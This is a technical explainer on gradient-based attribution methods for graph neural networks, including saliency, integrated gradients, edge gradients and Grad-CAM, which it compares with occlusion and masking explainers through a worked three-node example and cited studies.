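# Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM for graph neural networks, compared with occlusion and masking

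## What does a graph neural network compute, and what would explain one of its predictions?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as its input. The graph consists of nodes, edges that join some pairs of nodes, and a list of numbers, called features, for each node. Chemists use GNNs to predict from a molecule's atoms and bonds whether it is toxic. Other uses include sorting the papers in a citation network by subject and looking for fraud among accounts that trade with one another. The output is usually a score for each class, but the score for "toxic" alone doesn't show a chemist which atoms produced it.

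An explainer is a procedure that scores nodes, edges or features by their importance to one prediction of a trained model. Gradient-based explainers, such as saliency maps and Grad-CAM, compute how fast the class score changes when a number inside the network changes slightly. Occlusion and masking explainers remove or weaken part of the graph, run the network again and record how the output changes. The two kinds of explainer can rank the same nodes differently because of how the network calculates its output.

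### One layer of message passing

A graph with n nodes has an n × n adjacency matrix A, whose entry in row i and column j is 1 if an edge joins nodes i and j, and 0 otherwise. A second matrix, X, has one row of features per node. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) tested their model on Cora, a citation network with 2,708 documents as nodes and 5,429 citation links as edges. Each row of X shows which of 1,433 words appear in a document.

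A GNN layer updates all nodes at once, each from its neighbours. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight published models fit one scheme, message passing. Let h(v) be the vector that node v holds before the layer and h′(v) the vector it holds afterwards. Then

m(v) = Σ M(h(v), h(u), e(u,v)), summed over the neighbours u of v

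h′(v) = U(h(v), m(v))

Here M computes a message along each edge, and e(u,v) stands for any features of that edge, such as a bond type. U combines the summed messages with the current h(v). Training sets the weights in M and U. Before the first layer, h(v) is v's row of X.

Architectures differ in how much of each neighbour's vector gets through. The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling gives every node an extra edge to itself and then scales each incoming vector by the degrees at both ends:

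h′(v) = ReLU(W · Σ h(u) / √(d(u)·d(v))), summed over v and its neighbours

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, W is a trainable matrix, and d is the number of edges at a node, including its self-edge. On a path of three nodes, a–b–c, the two ends have d = 2 and the middle has d = 3. Node b therefore receives a's vector with weight 1/√6, about 0.41, and its own with weight 1/3. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) writes the GCN step as a plain mean, which is only approximate because the three weights arriving at b add up to 1.15 rather than 1. Since the weights depend on the degrees, deleting one edge can change the weights on others. If someone deletes the edge b–c, d(b) drops to 2 and the weight on the message from a to b rises from 0.41 to 0.5.

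Xu and colleagues proposed a layer without this scaling, the graph isomorphism network (GIN):

h′(v) = MLP((1 + ε)·h(v) + Σ h(u)), summed over the neighbours u of v

The MLP is a small ordinary neural network, and ε is a number fixed by the designer or learned during training. The update uses a plain sum because it preserves counts. If one node has two neighbours, each with feature 1, and another has three such neighbours, their neighbourhood means are the same, but their sums are 2 and 3. *Alleviating Limited Effectiveness and Multi-Class Collapse in Deep Graph-level Clustering* (2026) still uses this update to build its graph representations.

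In the graph attention network (GAT), which Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Graph Attention Networks*, the weights depend on what the nodes contain:

h′(v) = σ(Σ α(v,u) · W h(u)), summed over v and its neighbours

The outer σ is again a simple nonlinear function. To get α(v,u), the layer joins the transformed vectors of v and u end to end, multiplies the result by a trainable vector, and applies leaky ReLU, which scales negative values down instead of setting them to zero. A softmax over the results for v and all its neighbours then makes the weights add up to 1, so deleting an edge in a GAT raises the weights of the remaining edges at that node.

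Veličković and colleagues suggested that analysing the α values might help interpretability. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) object in *GNNExplainer* that an edge has the same attention weight whichever node's prediction is being explained, even though it can be essential for one node's label and irrelevant for another's. This objection seems right, at least for node-level predictions, and it is one reason people use a separate explainer even when the model has attention.

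### From node embeddings to a logit

A node's embedding is the vector it holds after a given layer. In the path a–b–c, the embedding of a after one layer combines the features of a and b. After two layers it also includes information from c, because b's embedding already included c's features after the first layer. After k layers, a node's embedding can draw on the features of nodes up to k edges away, which make up its receptive field. Graph structure outside the receptive field can still affect the embedding. In a one-layer GCN, for example, the edge b–c changes a's embedding even though c's features cannot reach a, because the edge counts towards d(b), which affects the weight of b's message to a.

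In node classification, such as assigning subjects to the documents in Cora, the model computes class scores for each node from that node's final embedding. In graph classification, the model scores the graph as a whole, so a readout first combines all the final node embeddings into a single vector, usually by summing or averaging them, and a classifier computes the class scores from that vector. In both cases, the score for a class before the final softmax or sigmoid is called the logit.

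What an explainer has to search depends on whether the prediction is for a node or a whole graph. Ying and colleagues point out that a node's computation graph, the nodes and edges whose messages reach it, determines all the information the model uses to make that node's prediction, so an explainer can ignore the rest of a large graph. When the prediction is for a whole graph, every node feeds the readout directly, so the explanation need not be connected. For example, two groups of atoms at opposite ends of a molecule can both matter.

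### A three-node example

A network small enough to check by hand helps to show how the methods differ. This example uses the path a–b–c again, with a single feature per node, which is 2 for a, 1 for b and 0 for c. The adjacency matrix has the rows (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). The network has one GIN layer with ε = 0, so each node adds its neighbours' features to its own to get a sum s. The node's embedding has two entries, called channels. Channel 1 is ReLU(s) and channel 2 is ReLU(s − 2). The logit is channel 1 minus channel 2, summed over all nodes.

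| Node | Feature | s | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| b | 1 | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| c | 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The logit is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. Because s is never negative here, channel 1 minus channel 2 equals min(s, 2), so a node's contribution grows with s until s reaches 2 and then stays flat. Nodes a and b are on the flat part, and c is on the slope. A sigmoid would turn a logit of 5 into a probability of 0.993 and a logit of 4 into 0.982, so lowering the logit from 5 to 4 reduces the probability by only about one percentage point. Explainers that work on the logit avoid this compression.

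The last column of the table divides the logit among the embeddings, and for some purposes these shares can serve as importance scores. But the feature of b enters all three sums, including the one listed under c, whose own feature is zero. The importance of b can therefore mean how much b's embedding adds at the readout, how much b's feature contributes to the output through every embedding it enters, or how the output would change if b and its two edges were removed. These three quantities can differ.

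### Nodes, edges and features

Explainers also differ in what they score. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) sorts them by whether they score nodes, edges, node features or walks along several edges. It separates all of these from model-level methods, which look for the patterns that lead a model to predict a class in general. Scoring the nodes of a molecule gives a heat map over its atoms. Feature scores are finer, and in a citation network they could single out one word in one document.

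Gradients are hard to apply to edges because a derivative needs a number that can vary, and a plain edge is either present or absent. Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019), in *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*, observe that if edges carry no features, or all carry the same ones, no gradient flows back to them, even though the existence of a connection is information. One workaround is to treat the 1 in the adjacency matrix as a weight and differentiate with respect to it. Baldassarre and Azizpour proposed collecting the scores at each message-passing step, so that the importance of a path can be read from the intermediate layers.

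### What the model used and what a person expects

Someone debugging a toxicity model wants to know which atoms its output depends on, whether or not that dependence makes chemical sense. A chemist may want to know which group of atoms makes the compound toxic. The same explanation answers both questions if the model has learned the chemistry. If the model instead relies on something that only correlates with toxicity, an accurate explanation should show that, even though it won't tell the chemist what makes the compound toxic.

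The benchmark *BAGEL* (2022) calls the two aims faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation alone can reproduce the model's behaviour, and plausibility, the explanation's closeness to human rationales. It usefully classifies plausibility as a test of the network rather than of the explanation.

Much of the field's evidence doesn't separate what a network uses from what is in the data, because researchers often score explainers against a structure that they planted there. Ying and colleagues attached 80 five-node "house" shapes to a random graph of 300 nodes, trained a network to recognise a node's position in a house, and counted an explanation as accurate if it gave high scores to the edges of the house. But *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the smaller squares and triangles inside the house also lead to the correct prediction in nearly all cases. A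 network may therefore need only a triangle, and an explainer that correctly returns just the triangle would score lower because it omits the house's other edges.

Faber and colleagues (2021), as summarised in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), describe a more extreme case. A network trained to distinguish motif A from motif B can detect only B. When B is missing, its bias terms, the constants it adds regardless of input, produce the answer A. No explainer can then find motif A in the network's computation, because the network does not use it. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) reports explanations, on synthetic graphs built from star shapes, that were far from the expected stars but from which the model could apparently identify the class better.

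An early experiment by Baldassarre and Azizpour shows the gap with a simple infection rule. The nodes in their graphs are people who are sick or healthy, and some are immune. A sick person infects a neighbour unless the neighbour is immune or the contact is only virtual. A person asked why node 2 became infected would name the sick neighbour, node 1, and the real contact between them. The squared gradient instead put high relevance on node 2 itself, because the model's output for node 2 would have been even higher if node 2 had been sicker at the start. This correctly describes the model's local behaviour, but it is an odd account of how the infection happened.

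A poor match with a planted motif has at least two possible causes, a bad explainer or a model that relied on something else, and we can't distinguish them from the match alone. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) concludes that explanations must reflect the model's behaviour even where it diverges from human labels. This is the better standard for comparing explainers, but it is harder to apply because nobody has a list of what a trained network used.

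### From image networks to graphs

The gradient methods came from computer vision. In 2014, Simonyan and colleagues published saliency maps for image classifiers, which show the size of the class score's gradient with respect to each pixel. The maps were easy to compute but often noisy. Class activation mapping (CAM), from 2016, instead explained predictions using the last convolutional layer, where a channel may respond to a face rather than an edge. It only worked for networks that average each channel over the image and feed the averages directly into the classifier. Grad-CAM (2017) removed this requirement by computing the channel weights from gradients.

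*Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pope, Kolouri and colleagues, 2019) extended all three methods to graphs. The extension is natural because an image can be treated as a lattice-shaped graph whose nodes are pixels, so a sum over pixel positions becomes a sum over nodes. The paper tested the methods on classifying whole graphs, both molecules and graphs of the objects in photographs. The summary table in *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) lists Grad-CAM under node classification, which does not match those experiments. The companion paper on molecules, *Discovering Molecular Functional Groups Using Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), gives the practical motive. People can easily check whether a heat map on a photograph covers the right object, but they cannot see which atoms give a molecule its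 properties.

Baldassarre and Azizpour presented their study at a workshop in 2019 and wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, it was the first to focus on explaining graph networks. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) also credits it as the first, though a first version of the molecule paper by Pope and colleagues appeared in December 2018. GNNExplainer, the first mask method designed for graphs, dates from March 2019. It learns a soft mask, a set of weights between 0 and 1 on edges and features, under which the network still makes the same prediction.

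Supporters of gradient methods and supporters of removal methods each had a reason to doubt the other approach on graphs. Ying and colleagues argued that the known faults of gradients get worse when the input is discrete, like an adjacency matrix, because the gradient can be very large but only over very small intervals. Baldassarre and Azizpour saw a problem with removal. They noted that greying out one pixel barely changes a photograph, while replacing a single atom can turn a molecule into a different compound or an invalid one.

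## How is a gradient turned into an importance score for a node or an edge?

A gradient describes how the network's output responds to very small changes in the numbers that represent a graph, so computing it doesn't require replacing any atoms. To explain one prediction, an explainer takes a single output, usually the logit of the predicted class, and computes its derivative with respect to every feature of every node.

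Deep-learning libraries compute the gradient in two steps. A forward pass runs the network from the features to the logit and stores the intermediate values. A backward pass then starts at the logit and applies the chain rule layer by layer until it reaches the features. One backward pass produces all the derivatives, which form a matrix of the same shape as X. Each row is the gradient vector for one node. For a document in Cora, that row holds 1,433 derivatives, one per word.

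In the path a–b–c each node has a single feature, so its gradient vector is a single number. The sums at a and b are on the flat part of min(s, 2), where the slope is 0, and the sum at c is on the part with slope 1. The feature of a enters the sums at a and b, so its gradient is 0 + 0 = 0. The feature of b enters all three sums, so its gradient is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. The feature of c enters the sums at b and c, so its gradient is 0 + 1 = 1. Saliency is the size of the gradient, so it is 0 for a and 1 for both b and c.

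The score of c means that a larger feature at c would raise the logit, not that c's current feature helped to produce it, since that feature is 0. Kakkad and colleagues make the general point that sensitivity does not accurately reflect importance.

With several layers, a feature can reach the logit by more than one route. In a two-layer GCN on the same path, a's feature reaches a's final embedding both through the self-edges of the two layers and through b. If every ReLU is active and W = 1, the direct route has weight 1/2 · 1/2 = 0.25 and the route through b has weight 1/√6 · 1/√6 ≈ 0.17, so the derivative is about 0.42. A backward pass through the whole graph adds up all the routes. Xie and Lu (2019), in *Interpreting and Understanding Graph Convolutional Neural Network using Gradient-based Attribution Method*, objected that existing gradient methods count only the direct route, because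 GCN code treats nodes as separate samples in a batch, and proposed enumerating the routes layer by layer. Their objection applies only to an implementation that splits the graph up.

The pooling step also affects the importance scores. A sum passes the gradient to every node unchanged, and a mean divides it by the number of nodes. A maximum passes each channel's gradient only to the node with the largest value in that channel. Baldassarre and Azizpour point out that this can leave an explanation incomplete. For example, if two sick neighbours could each account for an infection, max pooling credits only one of them.

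### Logit or probability?

The derivative of a sigmoid is p(1 − p), where p is the output probability. At a logit of 5, this factor is about 0.0066, so differentiating the probability instead of the logit would shrink the gradients in the three-node example from 0, 1, 1 to 0, 0.0066, 0.0066. Xie and Lu give this shrinkage as the reason for differentiating the output before its final softmax or sigmoid.

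With a single sigmoid the factor is the same for every node, so the ranking survives. A softmax over several classes can change the ranking as well, because the derivative mixes in the other classes. If z(k) is the logit of class k and p(k) its probability, then

∂p(c)/∂x = p(c) · (∂z(c)/∂x − Σ p(k) · ∂z(k)/∂x), where the sum runs over all classes k

A feature that raises every logit by the same amount has a gradient of zero here, even if it raises the logit of c a lot. That is reasonable when the goal is to explain why the model preferred c to the alternatives, but misleading when the goal is to find what counted as evidence for c. Differentiating the difference between two logits keeps the contrast between classes and avoids the shrinkage.

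### From a gradient vector to one number

Most nodes have many features, so the derivatives for a node's features must be combined into the single score a heat map needs. The original saliency maps for images used the maximum over the three colour channels. On graphs, Baldassarre and Azizpour used the squared norm, which is the sum of the squared derivatives. Pope and colleagues kept only the positive derivatives. *Evaluating Neighbor Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (Llorente, Fawzy and colleagues, 2023) used the mean absolute value.

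These choices can reorder the nodes. Suppose that three nodes p, q and r have four features each, with the following gradient vectors:

| Node | Gradient vector | Norm | Squared norm | Mean absolute value | Norm of the positive part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | (3, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | 9 | 0.75 | 3 |
| q | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| r | (−2, −2, −1, 0) | 3 | 9 | 1.25 | 0 |

Node r ties for first under the norm, ranks first under the mean and ranks last under the positive part. All of r's nonzero derivatives are negative, so increasing its features would lower the logit. The norm and the mean discard that sign. The positive part counts only features whose increase would raise the logit, so it makes r look irrelevant even though the model responds strongly to it. All the reductions discard the information about which feature was responsible.

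Squaring the norm keeps the ranking of nodes the same but increases the ratios between their scores. Node p scores 1.5 times as much as q under the norm and 2.25 times as much under its square. This can change which nodes someone keeps after rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 and applying a threshold.

Llorente and colleagues preferred the mean because a norm lets a few features with large derivatives dominate, as p's single large derivative does in the comparison with q. They left open which reduction is best. The answer probably depends on the use, since someone debugging a text classifier may well want the document with one decisive word ranked first.

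### Gradient times input

Saliency on Cora includes the derivatives for all the words that a document does not contain. Gradient times input removes them by multiplying each derivative by the feature's value before adding up:

score(v) = Σ x(v,j) · ∂z/∂x(v,j), where the sum runs over the features j of node v

Xie and Lu justify the product of gradient and input by analogy with a linear model. There, the output is Σ w·x plus a constant, so each feature adds exactly w·x. A nonlinear network is approximately linear close to a given input, with the gradient in place of w.

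On a–b–c the scores are 0 · 2 = 0 for a, 1 · 1 = 1 for b and 1 · 0 = 0 for c. They add up to 1, but the logit is 5. Near this input the logit equals x(b) + x(c) + 4, and gradient times input leaves out the constant 4. The sign of each product now also depends on the feature's value, and positive and negative products can cancel when they are summed over a node's features.

### Guided backpropagation

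Guided backpropagation changes how gradients pass backward through each ReLU. An ordinary backward pass lets the gradient through only if the ReLU was active in the forward pass. The guided version also blocks every negative gradient. Baldassarre and Azizpour, who applied it to graphs, say this concentrates the explanation on features that excite the output.

In the three-node network, channel 2 enters the logit with a minus sign, so its gradient is −1 and guided backpropagation blocks it. Channel 1 is active at all three nodes and passes on a gradient of 1. The features of a, b and c enter two, three and two sums respectively, so their scores are 2, 3 and 2. A network without channel 2 would have these same gradients and a logit of 7.

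The scores also depend on how the network is written. For the non-negative sums in this example, channel 1 minus channel 2 equals 2 − ReLU(2 − s). In that form, the only ReLU has a minus sign in front of it, so guided backpropagation blocks everything and all three scores are 0. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, hold that two networks that compute the same function should receive the same scores, a property they call implementation invariance. Ordinary gradients have this property.

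In practice the difference may be small. Llorente and colleagues compared four variants on two-layer GCNs and GATs: saliency, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over copies of the input with random noise) and Deconvnet (which uses a different rule at each ReLU). They deleted each node's neighbours in order of score and recorded how often the predicted class stayed the same. For a GCN with self-edges on Cora, all four variants scored 0.79 or 0.80. They suggest that the variants differ only in deeper networks, but in the three-node example one layer is enough because two channels oppose each other. They did not test gradient times input or integrated gradients, so their result doesn't show that all gradient methods are interchangeable.

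### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues also require sensitivity. If an input and a reference input, the baseline, differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must receive a nonzero score. Gradients fail this test wherever the output has flattened out, as it has for a. Integrated gradients avoids the problem by moving in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and averaging the gradient on the way:

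IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) · ∫ ∂F/∂x(i) dα, with the gradient taken at x′ + α(x − x′) and α running from 0 to 1

With a baseline of zero in the three-node example, the features at point α are 2α, α and 0, and the sums are 3α at a, 3α at b and α at c. The first two sums reach 2 at α = 2/3, so a and b have slope 1 for two thirds of the way and slope 0 after that. Node c has slope 1 throughout. The scores are

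- a: 2 · (2/3 + 2/3) = 8/3
- b: 1 · (2/3 + 2/3 + 1) = 7/3
- c: 0 · (2/3 + 1) = 0

The scores add up to 5, which is the logit at the input minus the logit at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. It holds because integrating a derivative along a path gives the total change, and it lets us treat the scores as shares of the output.

Completeness also holds for the probability, but the shares differ. Integrating the gradient of the logit assigns 53% of the total to a, while integrating the gradient of the sigmoid assigns it 57%, because the sigmoid is steepest near the baseline, where a's feature still has an effect.

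A computer approximates the integral with a finite number of points. With 10 equally spaced points, from α = 0.1 to α = 1, the first two slopes average 0.6 instead of 2/3, and the scores add up to 4.6. With 50 points, they add up to 4.96. The gap between the total and 5 is a convenient way to check whether there are enough points, though errors of opposite sign in different features can cancel.

### What counts as an absent feature?

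Integrated gradients scores are relative to the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, such as a black image. On graphs, people commonly set all features to zero and keep the edges.

A different baseline can change the explanation completely. If every node in a–b–c starts with feature 1 instead of 0, the baseline logit is 6. On the way to the actual input, a's feature rises from 1 to 2, but the sums at a and b are already on the flat part, so a receives 0. Node b's feature does not change, so b also receives 0. Node c's feature falls from 1 to 0, and c receives −1. Under this baseline, the explanation is only that c's low feature lowers the logit by 1.

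A zero baseline also gives a score of 0 to any feature whose value is 0, because x(i) − x′(i) is 0. Gradient times input does the same. This is a problem when a value of 0 carries information. If the infection experiment codes "not immune" as 0, neither method can attribute the infection even partly to a person's lack of immunity.

For molecules, the atom features often mark one chemical element with a 1 and all others with 0, so a row of zeros stands for no element. A network does not necessarily treat such an atom as neutral. *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018) reports that the model gave the all-zero molecule a neutral prediction only after that molecule was added to the training data. Each batch of 99 examples contained 33 real molecules and 66 all-zero molecules, half labeled 1 and half labeled 0, and the prediction for the all-zero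 molecule settled at 0.5. This method requires control over the training, and the explanation then applies to a different model from the one that ordinary training would have produced.

The baseline graph keeps its structure, which can affect the model's output. If a layer adds constants, its embeddings are nonzero even when the features are zero, and the next layer combines them along the edges. *MolLedger* (2026) encounters this when it compares pairs of molecules that share a core but differ in an attached group. The all-zero baseline predictions for the two molecules usually differ, and no atom's score accounts for that difference.

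In some networks, a zero row does mean that the node is absent. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set the weights of 14 molecular networks by hand so that each detects one known group of atoms. In these networks, a node with zero features can neither send nor receive messages, and the all-zero molecule gets an output of exactly 0. In one example molecule, saliency and gradient times input produced empty explanations, while integrated gradients ranked every atom in the target group above every atom outside it. In another molecule, however, integrated gradients scored a carbon outside the group higher than the nitrogen-containing part of the group, even though the baseline was sound.

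### Other paths and exact integrals

The straight line is one of many possible paths. In the three-node example, raising a's feature to 2 and then b's to 1 takes the logit from 0 to 4 and then to 5, so a receives 4 and b receives 1. In the opposite order, b receives 3 and a receives 2. Both pairs add up to 5, so completeness does not determine which pair to use.

Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two features with interchangeable roles and equal values. Averaging over all orders also has this property, but here it gives scores of 3 and 2, while the straight line gives 8/3 and 7/3. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that the known proofs for integrated gradients all fix the class of methods and the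 path in advance. The axioms are therefore good reasons to use the straight line if one accepts that framework, but they don't show that the intermediate graphs make sense.

Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, argue that a straight line is ill-defined on a discrete graph and replace it with a path through the graph's own nodes. The path follows a shortest route from the farthest node to the node whose prediction is being explained. At each step, the method multiplies the change in features from one node to the next by the gradient. It then adds up the products and divides by the length of the path. If there are several shortest paths, it adds their results, and it breaks ties between equally distant starting nodes with a measure that depends on the degrees of the nodes along the paths.

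The argument for the new path is weaker than it sounds, because interpolating the feature matrix while the edges stay fixed is well defined, as the three-node calculation shows. The stronger objection is that half a word or half an atom may not mean anything. The new method also does not satisfy completeness in its usual form. Simpson and colleagues prove a version for each path separately, but their proof uses continuous integrals, while the formula they compute takes one gradient per step.

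The researchers tested the method with a three-layer GCN on four synthetic datasets and three citation networks, comparing it with integrated gradients using zero, uniformly random and Gaussian-noise baselines. On the synthetic data, the overlap between the highlighted nodes and the planted motif, on a scale from 0 to 1, was between 0.10 and 0.23, while the best standard version of integrated gradients reached 0.06. Setting the features of the highlighted nodes to zero lowered the predicted probability by 0.018 on PubMed and 0.013 on CiteSeer, compared with 0.003 and 0.004 for the Gaussian baseline. On Cora, the Gaussian baseline produced a slightly larger drop, 0.008 against 0.007. These effects are small and reported without any measure of spread, and even an overlap of 0.23 misses most of the motif. The zero baseline's failure on the synthetic data may be more striking, since blanking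 the nodes it highlighted raised the predicted probability on all four datasets, when it should have lowered it.

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, keep the straight-line path but change the network. Their PolyGIN replaces each ReLU in a GIN with z + θz², where θ is a trainable number, and normalises using only linear operations. The logit is then a polynomial in the features. Each block can double its degree, so L blocks give a degree of at most 2^L, and the gradient along the path has a degree of at most 2^L − 1. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard integration rule, can therefore integrate the gradient exactly with 2^(L−1) points.

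One block needs only a single point, halfway along the path. Suppose that each node in a–b–c contributes s − s²/8 to the logit, which makes the logit 4.625. At the halfway point, the sums s are 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and the slopes 1 − s/4 are 0.625, 0.625 and 0.875. Multiplying each node's input by its gradient gives scores of 2 · 1.25 = 2.5 for a, 2.125 for b and 0 for c, which add up to exactly the logit.

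The four-block networks of Feng and colleagues needed eight points to reduce the gap in completeness to rounding error. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of an ordinary GIN on all five datasets, though PolyGIN trained for many more epochs on some of them, for example 800 instead of 100 on a set of mutagenic molecules. The method isn't exact for networks with ReLU, attention or batch normalisation, so it can't explain an existing model that uses them. Exactness also seems to make little difference to which nodes rank highest. When Feng and colleagues applied ordinary integrated gradients to the same PolyGIN models, it scored nearly the same in their removal tests. The main benefits are speed and not having to guess the number of points.

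### Gradients for edges

The gradient score for an edge is the derivative of the logit with respect to a weight ω that multiplies the message along that edge, taken at ω = 1, where the weight leaves the prediction unchanged. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) defines the edge gradient this way and treats an undirected edge as two directed ones.

In the three-node example, the edge a–b carries a message of 2 to b and 1 to a. Both nodes have slope 0, so the edge gradient is 0. The edge b–c carries a message of 0 to b, where the slope is 0, and a message of 1 to c, where the slope is 1. Its edge gradient is 1, all from the direction b to c. An edge gradient is thus a kind of gradient times input, with the message as the input.

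In a network with several layers the same edge carries a different message in each layer. He and colleagues also give each layer its own copy of the weight. The gradient for the edge from i to j in layer l is then a product of three factors:

∂z/∂ω = ∂z/∂h(j, l) · ∂h(j, l)/∂h(i, l−1) · h(i, l−1)

Here h(j, l) is the embedding of node j after layer l. The first factor accounts for every route from j to the logit through later layers, and the last factor carries the information that reached i in earlier layers. Summing the values over all layers gives the gradient for a single weight shared across layers, but the separate values show at which layer the model used the edge.

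A GCN scales messages by node degree, so its user must also decide whether ω, the weight of b–c, counts towards the degree of b. If it does, a small increase in ω also reduces the weight on a's message to b, at a rate of about 0.07 per unit of ω. If the degrees stay fixed, only the message along b–c changes. The two versions can give different scores, so an edge gradient for a GCN is ambiguous unless its user specifies which version they used.

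Integrated gradients also works for edges. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020) scales the messages from 0 to 1 and averages the gradient along the way. If both edges of a–b–c grow together from 0 to 1, the logit rises from 3 to 5, and the sum at b reaches 2 halfway. Edge a–b then scores 2 · 1/2 = 1, and edge b–c also scores 1. So a–b receives half of the total, although its plain gradient is 0.

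According to the same paper, this procedure underestimates the importance of information that travels across many edges. In a linear network, for example, a signal that crosses k edges, all at strength α, arrives with strength α^k, and the integral gives each edge only 1/k of the signal's value. An edge on a three-step route scores a third as much as an edge that delivers the same signal in one step, even though the signal cannot get through the longer route without it.

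### The cost in passes

| Method | Scores on a–b–c | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | a 0, b 1, c 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | a 0, b 1, c 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Guided backpropagation | a 2, b 3, c 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from zero, m points | a 8/3, b 7/3, c 0 | m | m |
| Edge gradient | a–b 0, b–c 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated edge gradient, m points | a–b 1, b–c 1 | m | m |

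Methods that use a single backward pass need no extra passes for graphs with more nodes or edges. SmoothGrad needs one forward and one backward pass for each noisy copy. For integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest 20 to 300 points, and *MolLedger* uses 256. Simpson and colleagues' graph-based version needs a gradient for each step of every shortest path. They leave to future work the problem of limiting the number of paths, which can be large.

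In node classification, each explained node has its own logit, so each requires a separate backward pass. Computing saliency for all 2,708 documents in Cora takes 2,708 backward passes, although they can share a single forward pass. Integrated gradients with 50 points takes 135,400 backward passes for the same task.

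## How does Grad-CAM score nodes, and what do its scores refer to?

Saliency, gradient times input and integrated gradients all trace the logit back to the node features, while CAM and Grad-CAM stop at the node embeddings. An embedding already mixes the features of several nodes, so a node's high score may have little to do with its own features.

### CAM divides the logit among the embeddings

CAM needs a network that averages its final node embeddings and feeds the average directly into a linear classifier. Let h(v,k) be channel k of node v's final embedding, n the number of nodes and w(k) the classifier's weight on channel k for the class in question. The readout e and the logit z are

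e(k) = (1/n) · Σ h(v,k), summed over all nodes v

z = Σ w(k) · e(k), summed over all channels k

Both steps are sums, so we can swap their order and add up the channels first:

z = (1/n) · Σ s(v), where s(v) = Σ w(k) · h(v,k)

Each s(v) depends only on the embedding of v, and the CAM score of v is ReLU(s(v)). The average of s(v) over all nodes is exactly the logit minus any constant that the classifier adds, which belongs to no node.

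The three-node network from the first section sums its embeddings instead of averaging them, so its Grad-CAM scores add up to the logit. With channel weights of 1 and −1, the scores are 2 for a, 2 for b and 1 for c, the same as the contributions in that section's table.

Arslan, Ktena and colleagues (2018), in *Graph Saliency Maps through Spectral Convolutional Networks*, applied CAM to graphs before Pope and colleagues did. Their nodes were 55 brain regions, and their network predicted a person's sex from the connections between regions at rest. It was right for 88% of 5,430 people in UK Biobank, a British health study. They added a mean readout after the last graph layer so that CAM would work. *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (2025) still uses this architecture and treats CAM as a final layer of the network.

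### Grad-CAM takes its weights from gradients

Many networks have more than one layer between the readout and the logit, so there is no single weight w(k) to read off. Grad-CAM computes a substitute β(k) by averaging the gradient of the logit over the nodes:

β(k) = (1/n) · Σ ∂z/∂h(v,k), summed over all nodes v

score(v) = ReLU(Σ β(k) · h(v,k)), summed over all channels k

In a network that meets CAM's requirements, raising h(v,k) by a small amount raises e(k) by 1/n of that amount and z by w(k)/n of it. This holds at every node, so β(k) = w(k)/n and each Grad-CAM score is the CAM score divided by n. Pope and colleagues omit this factor and write the two maps as equal. Their results are unaffected because they rescale the scores within each molecule, but the factor matters when comparing raw scores between graphs, since the same embedding scores half as much in a molecule of 40 atoms as in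 one of 20. With a sum readout the factor disappears, and Grad-CAM again gives 2, 2 and 1 in the three-node example.

Every node has the same gradient here, so averaging it over nodes doesn't change it. Grad-CAM at the last layer is therefore gradient times input, with each node's embedding in place of its features.

*Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology* (Jaume, Pati and colleagues, 2020) applies Grad-CAM to a network that CAM cannot handle, because a two-layer classifier follows the mean readout. Each graph represents an image of breast tissue, with one node per cell nucleus. All nodes share one gradient per channel at the last graph layer, because the logit depends on them only through their average. But this gradient describes the classifier only near the graph's own readout vector, so the channel weights can differ between graphs.

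The scores also stop adding up to the logit. Suppose the three-node network ends with ReLU(e(1) − e(2) − 3) instead of e(1) − e(2). The readout is (7, 2), so the logit is now 2. The gradients are still 1 and −1, and the scores are still 2, 2 and 1. They add up to 5, which differs from the logit because of the constant −3 inside the classifier. If e(1) − e(2) were below 3, the gradients and all the scores would be zero.

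It can be hard to tell from a paper which case applies. *Interpretable Graph Convolutional Network of Multi-Modality Brain Imaging for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2022) defines the logit as a linear function of the average embedding, but the trained network has three fully connected layers after the graph layers. Grad-CAM still works on this network, but its scores don't divide the logit exactly, as they would if the network matched the equations.

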